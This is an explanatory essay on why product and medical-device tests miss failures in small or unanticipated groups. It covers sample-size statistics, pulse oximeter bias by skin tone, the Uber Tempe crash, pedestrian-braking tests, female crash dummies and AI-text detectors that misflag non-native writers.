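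Even if the records were accurate, someone would still have to decide what to predict. The agency that runs Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, accepts only the 4% rule for sleep apnoea, as do many other insurers. The definition they choose affects who can get treatment paid for. Azarbarzin says the measurements need to be accurate for all patients, and that his team is not suggesting different diagnostic thresholds by race.

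The hospital scheme was meant both to save money and to help sick people, and a label based on total cost favours saving money. Neither cost nor illness measures how much a patient would gain from an extra nurse, which the hospital could learn only by comparing similar patients with and without one. Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to record who chose a system's objective, which alternatives they considered and why the proxy represents the goal. One alternative for this scheme was to predict avoidable costs, which would still have aimed to save money but would have raised the share of Black patients in the top 3% from 14.1% to 21.0%.

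## When too few people are tested to show the failure

Even with correct labels and some test cases from every group, developers can miss a failure because they have too few cases from the group it affects.

### What 40 cases can show

Suppose the company with the message sorter tests a new version on 2,000 messages. Patients over 85 wrote 40 of them (2%), and the program sorts 36 of those 40 correctly, or 90%. The managers want to know how it will do on all the messages that patients over 85 will send, but a different sample of 40 might have included more hard messages, or fewer. A program that is right on only 80% of such messages would still get 36 or more out of 40 about one time in thirteen.

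Statisticians describe this uncertainty, called sampling error, with a confidence interval. If many testers each drew their own sample and calculated a 95% interval from it, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true figure. A common approximation is

score ± 1.96 × √[score × (1 − score) / number of cases]

For small samples and high scores, a refinement called the Wilson interval works better. It gives 77% to 96% for 36 out of 40, so the program may be failing almost one in four of these messages or only one in 25. The whole test's score of 95% on 2,000 messages has an interval of about 94% to 96%. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many cases, because the width depends on the square root of the number of cases.

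A perfect score also leaves room for failures. If a program gets a proportion f of cases wrong, the chance that it gets n cases in a row right is (1 − f)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when f is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. So if the program had got all 40 messages right, it could still be getting up to about 7.5% of such messages wrong.

The number that matters may be smaller than 40. As *KAISEN* points out, only cases that truly have the condition help to estimate how many a system misses. If eight of the 40 messages are urgent and the program catches all eight, its false negative rate could still be as high as 31%. (This comes from the exact formula, because the rule of three is too rough for such a small number.)

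### How many cases a comparison needs

Before a test, developers can work out how many cases they need to tell two accuracies, p₁ and p₂, apart:

cases per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 is the usual cut-off for significance, as in the hiring study. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance, called its "power", of detecting a gap of the chosen size. For accuracies of 90% and 95%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 cases from each group. To get 430 cases from a group that makes up 2% of messages, the company would need a random test set of about 21,500.

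The company could use somewhat fewer messages, because the other 98% would give an almost exact measure of the larger group's accuracy. About 285 messages from patients over 85 would then be enough, but collecting that many would still require a test set of more than 14,000. It would be cheaper to seek out messages from patients over 85 and test on 430 from each group. The company would then have to weight the two results by the groups' real shares to get an overall score.

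By the same arithmetic, the test with the original 40 messages has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the program's accuracy for patients over 85 is about 76% or lower, assuming it is 95% for everyone else. This gap of 19 percentage points is the test's minimum detectable effect. Smaller gaps will usually come out as "no significant difference".

### Smaller groups and false alarms

Combining traits makes the groups smaller. Suppose 10% of the 2,000 messages come from patients over 75, 20% from patients with diabetes and 10% from second-language writers. If these traits are unrelated, 200 messages come from patients over 75, 40 from patients over 75 with diabetes, and four from patients with all three traits. A company that records two sexes, four age bands, five ethnic groups and two language groups has 80 combinations to check, averaging 25 messages each.

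Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. If a program treats 20 groups equally well and the company tests each at the usual 5% level, the company should expect one significant result by chance, on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one such result is 64%. A team that investigates every significant result will waste time on gaps that don't exist, and may learn to ignore the real ones.

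The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 groups, each gap needs a p-value below 0.0025. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if there is no real difference. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which the hiring study used, is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.0025, the next with 0.005, the third with 0.0075 and so on. It then flags the largest p-value that is within its limit and all the smaller ones.

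Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.04, and the other 15 are above 0.05. The company would flag five groups without a correction, two with Benjamini–Hochberg and one with Bonferroni.

Corrections also make real failures harder to detect. With the Bonferroni limit for 20 tests, telling 90% from 95% takes about 820 cases per group instead of 430. The company would need fewer cases per group if it checked fewer groups, but it may then leave out a group that the system fails.

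*KAISEN* shows that the gaps an audit reports depend partly on how much data it has for each group. The researchers generated artificial patient records for 16 diseases, divided the patients by 15 traits such as insurance and housing, and counted the diseases in which each trait showed a significant gap. The rank correlation between this count and gap size was 0.56. It rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by its minimum detectable effect, the smallest gap the data could reliably detect.

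A clean result may mean that there is no gap, that the auditors looked at the wrong groups or features, or that they had too little data. The report can look the same in all three cases. In another of the *KAISEN* experiments, a tool for diagnosing the cause of a gap classified all 144 controlled cases correctly. But when the researchers ran it on the wrong columns of data, it identified none of 48 cases and gave no warning. Reporting each group's confidence interval or minimum detectable effect would at least show readers which groups had too little data.

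### Missing group labels

Often the auditor can't even count the cases from a group, because the records don't identify its members. One reason is that European data protection law restricts the use of information such as ethnicity and health, with exceptions, and many organisations decide not to collect it.

People may also decline to answer, as about 60% of the pymetrics applicants did when asked their race. If the same share of patients over 85 left out their age, the company could identify only 16 of the 40 messages from that group. A larger sample would not correct for any differences between those who answer and those who don't.

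Some groups have no label because nobody thought to record one, as with the patients whose collapsed lungs had no chest drain. Skin tone is also often missing. *Smartphone tristimulus colorimetry for skin-tone analysis at common pulse oximetry anatomical sites* notes that hospitals don't routinely measure it or keep it in health records, so clinicians use race or ethnicity instead. But skin tone varies widely among people who report the same race. If a device fails only people with very dark skin, and they make up half of a recorded racial group, the gap measured for the whole group will be half the gap for those people. An auditor would then need roughly four times as many cases to detect it, because the number needed varies with the inverse square of the gap.

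### An approval test with ten volunteers

All these problems affected the testing of pulse oximeters, the devices used to produce the sleep-apnoea scores in the previous section. An oximeter measures how much red and infrared light the blood absorbs. The ratio between the two depends on how much oxygen the blood is carrying, so the device uses it to estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen.

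To test a device, a laboratory has healthy volunteers breathe air with less oxygen than normal until their saturation falls, in steps, to about 70%. At each step, staff compare the oximeter's reading with a sample of arterial blood. They then combine all the readings into one figure, the root mean square error:

error = √[average of (reading − blood value)²]

Squaring stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling out, and makes large errors count for more. But the average still covers all the volunteers together. Suppose a manufacturer tests ten people, takes the same number of readings from each and must stay below 3%:

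| | People | Average error | Scatter around that average | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 8 | 0 points | 2 points | 2.0% |
| Darker skin | 2 | 4 points too high | 3 points | 5.0% |
| Everyone | 10 | 0.8 points too high | | 2.9% |

The squared errors average 4 for the lighter-skinned volunteers and 25 for the darker-skinned ones. Across all ten people the average is 8.2, and its square root is 2.9, so the device passes. But when a darker-skinned patient's true saturation is a dangerously low 88%, the device will typically show 92%.

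The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical devices for sale, has recommended this mix of volunteers since 2013. It advised testing at least ten healthy adults, of whom at least two, or 15% if that is more, should have "darkly pigmented" skin, but it did not define the term. In Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, Michael Lipnick and colleagues list the small sample and the vague definition among the guidance's faults.

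Taking more readings from the same two people would not help much, because each person's readings tend to share that person's error. Even if a device misread 78% of darker-skinned people, two of them chosen at random would both get accurate readings about one time in twenty.

Many manufacturers may not have followed even this recommendation. Kadija Ferryman and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University searched 767 public summaries of FDA clearances for 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour. According to the trade magazine RT, at least one term appeared in 4.1% of summaries from before the guidance and 25% of those from 2016 to 2024. Some manufacturers may have tested darker-skinned people without mentioning it in the summary, so the search can't show exactly how many complied.

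Early research had the same weakness. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* includes a study of 21 heart surgery patients that found no significant difference by skin pigmentation, but only four of the patients were in the darker group. If patients' errors varied as much as the study's overall figures suggest, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, the study could reliably have detected only a difference of about 2.5 points or more. *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, a 2024 review, found eight laboratory studies from 1976 to 2023, with 438 volunteers in total. Only three of the eight studies had assessed skin tone.

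### The 2020 hospital finding

Hospitals had far more data than the laboratories. Doctors often take arterial blood samples from patients who are also wearing an oximeter, so the records contain many pairs of readings. In 2020, Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan searched such records for patients whose oximeter showed 92% to 96% while their blood sample showed less than 88%. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, reports that 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients had low oxygen that the device had missed. It warns that a hospital might send such a patient home because of a 92% reading.

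The study relied on recorded race and could not measure skin tone. It was also retrospective, so nobody had arranged to take the reading and the blood sample at exactly the same moment. Carolyn Hendrickson, who later presented a trial designed to avoid both problems, told Healio (2025) that the finding had led to more research in two years than had been done in the previous two decades.

### Larger trials with measured skin tone

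Hendrickson's trial, EquiOx, covered 631 intensive-care patients at a San Francisco hospital between 2022 and 2024. Staff watched the oximeter during the blood draw and measured skin colour with an instrument. The American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025) reports that readings were too low in every skin-tone group, by a median of 1.7 points overall. They were less often too low for patients with darker skin, and the adjusted difference between dark and light skin was only 0.5 points.

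On average, the oximeters were slightly closer to the truth for darker-skinned patients. But a reading that is too high can hide an emergency, rather than cause a false alarm as a low one does. One reading in five was too high, and these were more common among patients with dark skin, diabetes or poor circulation. The root mean square error was 3.9%, above the 3% limit for laboratory tests. Only 14% of the patients, or about 88 people, had dark skin.

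A British trial deliberately recruited more patients with darker skin. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five cheap fingertip oximeters that the National Health Service had given to covid patients to use at home. They calculated beforehand that 900 patients would give at least a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 1.5 points between intermediate and dark skin. They enrolled 903 people in 24 intensive-care units, about half of them with brown or dark skin. Ethnicity was missing for 166 patients, whose records said "not stated" or could not be linked, but the researchers had measured everyone's skin tone and could still include these patients in the main comparison.

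For the same true saturation, readings were 0.6 to 1.5 points higher for a typical patient with dark skin than for one with light skin, depending on the model. This small shift greatly increased missed cases. The health service had told patients at home to seek medical help if their reading was 94% or lower, so the researchers counted how often a device showed more than 94% when the blood value was 92% or less. With the worst model, this happened 26.9% of the time for lighter skin and 62.2% for darker skin. With the best, the rates were 1.2% and 7.6%. A darker-skinned patient using the best model was therefore much less likely to have low oxygen missed than a lighter-skinned patient using the worst.

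Suppose a device's readings for patients at 92% are right on average and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. About 16% of the readings will be above 94%. If readings for darker-skinned patients are 1.5 points higher on average, about 40% of them will be above 94%, but the root mean square error will rise only from 2.0% to 2.5%. The manufacturer could still report that the device is well within the limit for both groups.

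Martin and colleagues found that the root mean square error did not reliably reflect the effect of skin tone. All five models read too high when saturation was low and too low when it was high. The extra upward shift for darker skin therefore increased the error at low saturation, when patients are in danger, and often reduced it at high saturation. This might help explain the small average difference in EquiOx, if most of its patients had fairly normal oxygen levels. The two trials also used different devices, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

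Even 903 patients were too few to measure precisely how often the devices missed a saturation below 88%, the most serious failure. Only 95 of the trial's 5,656 blood samples were that low, and if these were spread evenly, about 16 came from patients with dark skin. The estimated miss rates tended to rise with darker skin but were imprecise. The patients were also critically ill, and poor circulation in their fingers may have made the bias larger than it would be at home.

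Results from other trials differ on the size of the bias, and some on whether it exists. Martin and colleagues cite a study of 394 intensive-care patients that found more bias with darker skin, and one of 400 hospital patients that found no effect. In both, skin tone was judged by eye. *Skin Pigmentation and Pulse Oximeter Accuracy in the Intensive Care Unit*, a pilot study, found that a hospital-grade device overestimated by 1.00 point more in patients with dark skin than in other patients. The 95% interval was 0.25 to 1.76 points, so the true difference could be minor or larger than any in the British trial. According to Martin and colleagues, the pilot had only 12 patients, five of them with dark skin.

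The manufacturer Masimo has announced better results for its own technology. Sleep Review reports that a feasibility study of 50 critically ill patients with a range of skin tones found no cases of missed low oxygen and a root mean square error of 1.47%. By the rule of three, zero cases in 50 patients is compatible with a rate of up to 6%. If 15 of the patients had dark skin, the upper limit for them would be about 18%. The uncertainty is probably greater, because a device can miss low oxygen only in patients who have it. The company planned a larger trial with 502 patients.

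### The 2025 draft guidance

The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (January 2025) proposed a much larger test, with at least 150 healthy volunteers and 3,000 pairs of readings. Staff would sort the volunteers into three groups using the Monk scale, a chart of ten skin tones, and each group would make up at least a quarter of the total. Staff would also measure skin colour with an instrument, and at least half of the darkest group would have to fall below a set value.

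To pass, a device would need a root mean square error below 3%, including at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. The draft also requires the average errors for any two skin-tone groups to differ by less than 1.5 points at saturations above 85%, and by less than 3.5 points from 70% to 85%. Both limits must be met with statistical significance. The agency expects that testing 150 people would give at least an 80% chance of showing that a good enough device meets these requirements.

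The draft reverses the burden of proof. Under the old approach, a small sample helped the manufacturer because a real difference could easily go unnoticed. A small sample would now count against the device, because it gives a wide interval and the draft fails devices with wide intervals. The hypothetical device that passed with ten volunteers would fail the new group comparison, since its readings differ by 4 points between lighter and darker skin. With a quarter of the volunteers in the darker group, its overall error would also rise to just over 3%.

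Martin and colleagues think the limits may still be too loose. A device with a difference just under 1.5 points could pass, although differences of about that size were associated with many more missed cases in their trial. Lipnick and colleagues point out that the definition of the darkest group would allow a study in which only 12.5% of volunteers, or about 19 people, had dark skin by objective measurement. They also object that manufacturers could keep warming volunteers' hands, which strengthens the signal and might hide differences between skin tones.

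Their main worry, though, is that 150 volunteers may be too many. They would let manufacturers justify a smaller study, because the number needed depends on how much a device's readings vary. They say few laboratories can run such tests and that perhaps only one or two manufacturers could complete them soon. Patients could suffer if oximeters became scarcer or more expensive as a result.

The guidance would be voluntary even in its final form, and it would not cover oximeters sold as general wellness products. Many of the devices people buy online are in this category, and the FDA does not review them before sale.

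The agency does not appear to have finalised the draft by early December 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that the guidance was a second-tier priority for the coming fiscal year, meaning the agency will publish it if it has the resources. Until the draft is final, the 2013 recommendation of ten volunteers remains in place. The international standard for oximeters, which British regulators expect manufacturers to meet, also calls for only ten people and has no requirement on skin tone, though it is being revised.

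## Assumptions about the typical person in cars and other machines

A bigger sample can reveal a failure only if the test is designed to include the people the failure affects. When designers write requirements and testers choose cases, they usually have a default user in mind, often without saying so. They may leave out anyone who differs from that user before the developer collects any data.

Suppose the company with the message sorter started from the requirement "patients write about themselves", so its engineers had the program take the patient's age from the sender's account. When a 34-year-old mother writes that her three-week-old baby has a fever, the program treats it as a 34-year-old's fever and answers "can wait". The company's test can't reveal this error because staff must discard any message about someone other than the sender as invalid.

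The company could collect another 10,000 messages from parents, but staff would discard those too. Even if staff kept them for training, the program would still start from the wrong age. This problem differs from a gap in the training data, where the design allows for a group but the program has too few examples of it. Here, somebody has to change the requirement and the test instructions before more data can help much.

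### Designers who take themselves as typical

One source of default users is the "I-methodology", a term introduced in Akrich's *User Representations* (1995). Designers who use it treat themselves as representative of the people they design for, usually without noticing.

In *Gendered User-Representations*, Rommes (2000) looked for assumptions about the typical person in the Digital City, an online service that opened in Amsterdam in January 1994. It offered free email and internet access, and its founders wanted it to be easy enough for people who knew nothing about computers to use. But a survey found that only 9% of its users were women, and most were young and highly educated.

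A team of six men and one woman then designed a new version, which came out that October. Most of them were hackers, including some who had maintained the old version. They were too busy to act on users' requests unless the users did the programming themselves, and the four users who joined the team on those terms were all male hackers. The new graphical version needed a fairly powerful computer, a colour monitor and a fast modem, but the women who used the service tended to have older machines and slower connections. Users also had to switch to another program to talk to each other, and women talked to other users more often than men did.

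Oudshoorn, Rommes and Stienstra (2004), in *Configuring the User as Everybody*, argued that aiming a product at "everybody" is itself a problem because it gives designers no particular person to check their ideas against. They added a second case, New Topia, a commercial service that people used through a television and a phone line. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, the company did little testing before the launch and later found that its users were mainly young single men without computers.

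Two Dutch online services from the early 1990s are a narrow basis for a general theory. The 9% figure also comes from before the redesign, and Rommes writes that a more balanced team had designed the first version. The low number may reflect who was online in 1994 more than who designed the service. Neither case includes a comparison with a similar service designed by a different team.

Later researchers found the idea too simple. *User Representations as a Design Resource* cites a review that found more than 30 sources of designers' ideas about users, including regulations, earlier products and business plans. It also describes a project in which a manufacturer's management banned contact with outside users to keep the work secret. The designers relied on former professional users among the staff and on what the company had learned from earlier products, and the new product got very good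 reviews in final testing. So designers can sometimes do well without meeting new users, and they can inherit a bad assumption even when they don't use themselves as the model for the user. In the car industry, test standards are probably a stronger source of such assumptions than the designers' own habits.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software did in its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

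The software detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and gave most objects a goal typical of their class. A vehicle's goal, for example, was usually to continue along its lane. The software then predicted the object's path from this goal and its previously tracked positions.

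Three design choices made the woman hard for this process to handle:

- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk got no goal. The software could still predict that someone would cross there, but only from the person's speed and direction, and only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.
- It treated an object in the "other" class as stationary.
- Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored its earlier positions and started again.

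The car's records show how these choices combined:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
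| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Until the last second and a half, it predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane, although she was walking steadily across the road.

Going by the recorded speeds, the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the crash. It could have stopped in about 42 metres within the braking limits that Uber had set. At 1.2 seconds before the crash, it had about 22 metres left, which was too little to stop. Uber had also programmed the software to delay emergency braking for one second, in case of a false alarm, and to leave emergencies to the human operator, who was looking down towards her phone as it streamed a video.

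The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and the woman's decision to cross there, which drugs may have affected.

The NTSB doesn't explain how Uber came to leave such crossings out of the software's list of goals. The company knew about them. Operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing away from a crosswalk, and Uber's training prepared them for it. Its cars had already travelled this route about 50,000 times. Those trips could supply more recordings of pedestrians without adding the missing goal to the software's design.

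The fleet's crash record did not reveal the problem either. In the 18 months before Tempe, Uber's cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in self-driving mode. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car, and in two a passing pedestrian vandalised it. The Uber car hit a bent post in one of the remaining two and a parked car in the other.

Missing data may still have played a part. If Uber had trained the software on more people pushing bicycles, it might have classified the woman correctly and consistently, and could then have predicted her path from her movement. But the software would still have ignored an object's past movement whenever its class changed, which would have been dangerous for anyone who was hard to classify, such as a person in a wheelchair or a child on a scooter.

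After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it could predict that a pedestrian might cross anywhere, and so that it kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. In Uber's own simulation, a version from September 2018 classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. That version also included six months of other work, so the simulation can't show how much each change contributed.

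### Reflective clothing and emergency braking

Many ordinary cars now have automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when sensors detect a likely collision. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, rates how well these systems avoid pedestrians. In its standard test, the adult and child dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers.

*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (IIHS, 2025) reports tests in which researchers varied the clothing on a pedestrian dummy. They drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards the adult dummy as it crossed the track in the dark. It wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket over black trousers, or black clothes with reflective strips along the limbs and joints, placed as they are on road workers' outfits. The researchers ran the tests with no street lighting,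 with 10 lux on the crosswalk, and with 20 lux, the level that federal guidance recommends.

The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. The institute published percentages, which would fit 21 and 22 collisions if each car made 25 runs. The Subaru Forester hit it once. With low-beam headlights, the cars reduced their speed by these average amounts:

| Car | Street lighting | Black clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothes |
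|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Some of these differences may be due to chance. It would be odd, for instance, if the Honda really detected a person in white better in dimmer light. But neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all for the reflective strips in any lighting. The strips help human drivers, who quickly recognise the moving pattern as a person. David Kidd, who led the study, thinks the strips probably confused the cars' sensors, though the institute doesn't know exactly why.

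A buyer could not have learned this from the ratings. In the institute's night-time test, with the dummy in its usual clothes, the CR-V had earned "advanced", the second-highest grade. If Honda's engineers checked their system only against that dummy, they would not have seen the problem either. They could add thousands of pictures of road workers to the training data, but the test score would not show whether the pictures had helped.

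The study covers only three models, and its dummy wore black, while road workers usually wear bright orange or yellow, so it doesn't establish how often cars fail to brake for people in standard safety gear. But the Subaru's results show that a carmaker could already build a system that handles the strips.

IIHS had earlier found a similar gap in its own tests of pedestrian braking, which it originally ran only in daylight. *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* describes how IIHS repeated the tests in full darkness with eight small SUVs, including some with its top daytime rating. Across all conditions, cars with pedestrian braking have 27% fewer pedestrian crashes, but the benefit is negligible on dark roads, and most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night. IIHS has since given night-time performance more weight in its ratings, and carmakers are working to improve it in response.

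Children are a different case, because the standard test already includes a child dummy. In 2023, Li and colleagues tested eight academic pedestrian detectors on street photographs and found that they missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults. Children take up less of the picture than adults at the same distance, and they are probably rarer in training photographs, so more data might help. The detectors worked from single images, while a production car may also use radar and track a child over many frames, so its miss rate could be quite different.

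### Crash-test dummies

*Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026), a report to Congress from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which sets US vehicle safety standards, explains that early crash test dummies were designed around a midsize man. Designers then scaled this body down to represent a small woman and up to represent a large man.

The required US frontal crash and airbag tests for certain vehicles do include a small female dummy, according to the Federal Register's *Anthropomorphic Test Devices; HIII 5th Percentile Female Test Dummy; Incorporation by Reference* (2025). "5th percentile" means that only about one woman in twenty is smaller. The trade newsletter DealershipGuy's *Transportation department debuts more accurate female crash test dummy* (2025) gives the dummy's size as 4 feet 11 inches and 108 pounds, and describes it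 as a scaled-down man with breasts. Scaling down a male dummy keeps its male proportions, but a woman's pelvis is rounder and holds a seat belt differently, according to Chris O'Connor, head of the dummy maker Humanetics, who is quoted in the newsletter.

Women face a higher risk of death than men in comparable crashes, but the gap is smaller in newer cars. A 2013 NHTSA study, based mostly on cars that predate modern belts and airbags, found that women's risk was 17% higher. A later analysis of front-seat occupants found that it was 18.3% higher in cars from model years 1960 to 2009 and 6.3% higher in cars from model years 2010 to 2020.

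NHTSA compared men's and women's injuries, adjusting for crash type, belt and airbag use, and seating position. In frontal crashes, women had higher odds of most types of injury of at least moderate severity, especially to the legs. For most types of serious injury, including those to the head and chest, the difference was not statistically significant. But serious injuries are less common than moderate ones, so a real difference would be harder to detect.

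It is uncertain how much of the gap comes from the choice of dummy. When NHTSA reviewed individual fatal crashes in which the occupants had modern belts and airbags, it found that personal factors such as age, height, belt use and seating position played a part for 32% of the women and 18% of the men. A better dummy could represent a short driver who sits close to the wheel, but not one who wears the belt incorrectly. The gap in deaths also narrowed before any advanced female dummy was ready. The small female dummy entered US tests in the early 2000s and may have helped, but too much else about cars changed over the same decades to attribute the narrowing to it.

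Svensson (2026), in *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests*, offers more direct evidence that the choice of dummy affects test results. Svensson chose seats from the Saab 9-3 and the Audi A4 because they had protected women's and men's necks differently in real crashes. When both seats were tested at 16 km/h, a dummy of an average woman moved noticeably differently from one of an average man, and Svensson concludes that results for one sex can't stand in for the other. Official and consumer tests both use the average man to represent the average adult.

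Tests of two seats can show that a male dummy may miss a difference, but they can't show how often this happens. Svensson writes that most car models, though not all, protect men better than women against whiplash. NHTSA found few significant differences between the sexes in rear crashes, but it counted only injuries of at least moderate severity, and doctors usually class whiplash as minor. That threshold would exclude most of the injuries that Svensson studied, even though whiplash can disable people for years.

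### US rules on a female dummy in 2026

NHTSA has spent about a decade developing THOR-05F, a replacement for the small female dummy. *NHTSA's THOR-05F Development Update* (Hutter, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2026) dates the first three prototypes to 2015–2018. The new dummy's shape is based on female bodies, and it has more than 150 sensors. An early version did well in the front seat, but in rear-seat tests at 56 km/h parts of its chest broke and the researchers lost data. They redesigned the chest, and the new version was undamaged in the same test.

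The government published the design in November 2025. Manufacturers can now build the dummy and carmakers can try it, but no rule requires them to. The U.S. Department of Transportation said in its press release on the design (2025) that it would consider the dummy for safety ratings and mandatory tests after issuing a final rule. The headline of NBC News' *Federal government to require car companies to use female crash test dummies* is therefore premature. According to the article itself, the dummy was not expected to appear in new-car tests until 2027 or 2028.

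The scoring rule is also incomplete. Testers need injury criteria to convert the forces and movements recorded by a dummy's sensors into a woman's risk of an injury such as a broken rib. To develop these criteria, researchers put the dummy and the bodies of women who have died through matching impacts, then relate the dummy's readings to the injuries in the bodies. In its 2026 report, NHTSA lists this work as still in progress for the neck, chest, abdomen, pelvis and legs. A companion dummy for side crashes is further behind because its chest did not respond enough like a human chest, and NHTSA is waiting for redesigned parts.

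Even when THOR-05F is ready, it will represent a small woman. Most women are larger than this dummy and differ in shape from the midsize male one. NHTSA has supported a computer model of an average-sized woman and used it to simulate crashes. It is now collecting data to help it decide whether it needs a physical dummy of that size. It is also collecting data on women over 70 and women with obesity for computer models.

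## Assumptions about the typical user in language models

Tests of language models also assume a default user. The typical test question is a complete, grammatical paragraph of standard English that contains every fact needed to answer it, and the right answer doesn't depend on who is asking or how they feel.

Suppose the company with the message sorter builds a chatbot that advises patients directly, and tests it on questions that doctors wrote. One describes a 58-year-old man who has had pressure in his chest for 40 minutes, with sweating and pain down his left arm. A real patient with the same symptoms might write "feeling a bit off, could it be stress?" in his second language, and mention his arm only if the chatbot asks. A good score on the doctors' questions is weak evidence that the chatbot would handle his message well.

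### Detectors of AI-written text

Many schools and universities use programs that estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text. A false positive (human writing attributed to AI) can lead to an accusation of cheating.

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on human-written essays: 91 practice essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, from a Chinese educational forum, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, compared with 5.2% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one. A developer who tested only on the American essays would have missed the much higher error rate on the TOEFL essays.

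Many detectors of that period relied on perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model:

perplexity = 1 / (average probability the model gave to each word that actually came next)

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a language model gives to the words in a text. If the model gave each word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Language models tend to pick likely words, so low perplexity is a sign of AI writing, but people with a limited vocabulary also pick likely words. The 18 TOEFL essays that every detector flagged as AI-written had significantly lower perplexity than the other TOEFL essays.

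To test this explanation, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT give the TOEFL essays a more native-sounding vocabulary, and the share flagged as AI-written fell to 11.8%. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the share rose to 56.7%. Liang and colleagues count these flags as errors, although ChatGPT had rewritten part of each essay.

The TOEFL essays were also short, with a median of 104 words. *Ghostbuster* (2023), a paper on a newer detector, reports that every detector it tested was more than 95% accurate on longer texts by non-native writers, including a larger set of TOEFL essays with a median of 315 words. It attributes most of the poor result on the 91 essays to their length. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic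 Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). The same paper describes claims that detectors also mistake autistic people's writing for AI, but the evidence it cites is anecdotal.

The best commercial detectors may no longer have this problem. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran the commercial detector GPTZero on essays from 7,462 applications to an American master's program. Applicants in the first three admissions cycles wrote before ChatGPT was in general use, so any flag on their essays was almost certainly a mistake. GPTZero flagged practically none of these essays, and the researchers found no sign that mistakes were more common for international applicants or for people who had taken an English test. However, the essays were 250–500 words long, applicants to a competitive master's program probably write better English than most learners,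 and the researchers counted only high-confidence flags.

Human readers made more mistakes. When admissions staff judged a sample of the essays, about a third of those they thought were AI-written were probably human, according to GPTZero's classification. They also gave suspected essays lower marks than others of similar measured quality. Giving up a detector therefore doesn't remove a university's risk of false suspicion, though it is unclear from the study whether non-native writers face a greater risk.

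How often non-native writers are wrongly flagged depends greatly on which AI-text detector an institution chooses. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native academics had sent to an editing company between 2018 and 2022. Six detectors flagged more than 88% of the manuscripts, and four flagged fewer than 1%. Improving the English did not reliably reduce false positives. When Park and colleagues tested versions polished by the company's human editors, MAGE's false positive rate fell from 16.7% to 7.6%, but Fast-DetectGPT's rose from 25.2% to 31.6%.

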